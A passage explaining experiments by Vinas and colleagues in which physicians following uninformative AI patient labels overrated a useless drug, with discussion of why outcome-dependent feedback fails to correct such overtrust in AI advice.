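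The second experiment rules out part of this explanation, because the expected recovery rate was 70% for both labels regardless of how many patients the physicians treated. Physicians still rated the drug about 20 points higher for patients with the high-sensitivity label. They may have judged the drug by the number of patients who recovered after treatment, which would be about 16 with that label and eight with the other. Physicians who treated more low-sensitivity patients rated the drug higher for them (a correlation of 0.57), but they may have treated more because they already believed the drug worked.

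In both experiments, the ratings for patients with the high-sensitivity label were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have reported this recovery rate without subtracting the patients who would have recovered anyway. This would explain why they saw a large benefit in a useless drug, but not why they rated it lower for the other patients.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been partly reasonable. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and they may have assumed that the AI had been tested, since nobody told them whether it had. In the first experiment, the physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 after seeing all 60 patients. The experiments had no group with labels from a human expert, so they don't show that the problem is specific to AI. Vinas and colleagues had found a similar pattern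 in an earlier study of the general public.

People can overrate an AI that shares their mistakes or argues well for wrong answers. Feedback that directly shows whether each piece of advice was right can correct this, but outcomes that depend on the user's own decisions may not. A physician who treated every patient could have found that the labels made no difference, but not whether the drug worked. Learning that would have required leaving some patients of each kind untreated, and the average physician in the first experiment left only about three of the 30 high-sensitivity patients untreated.
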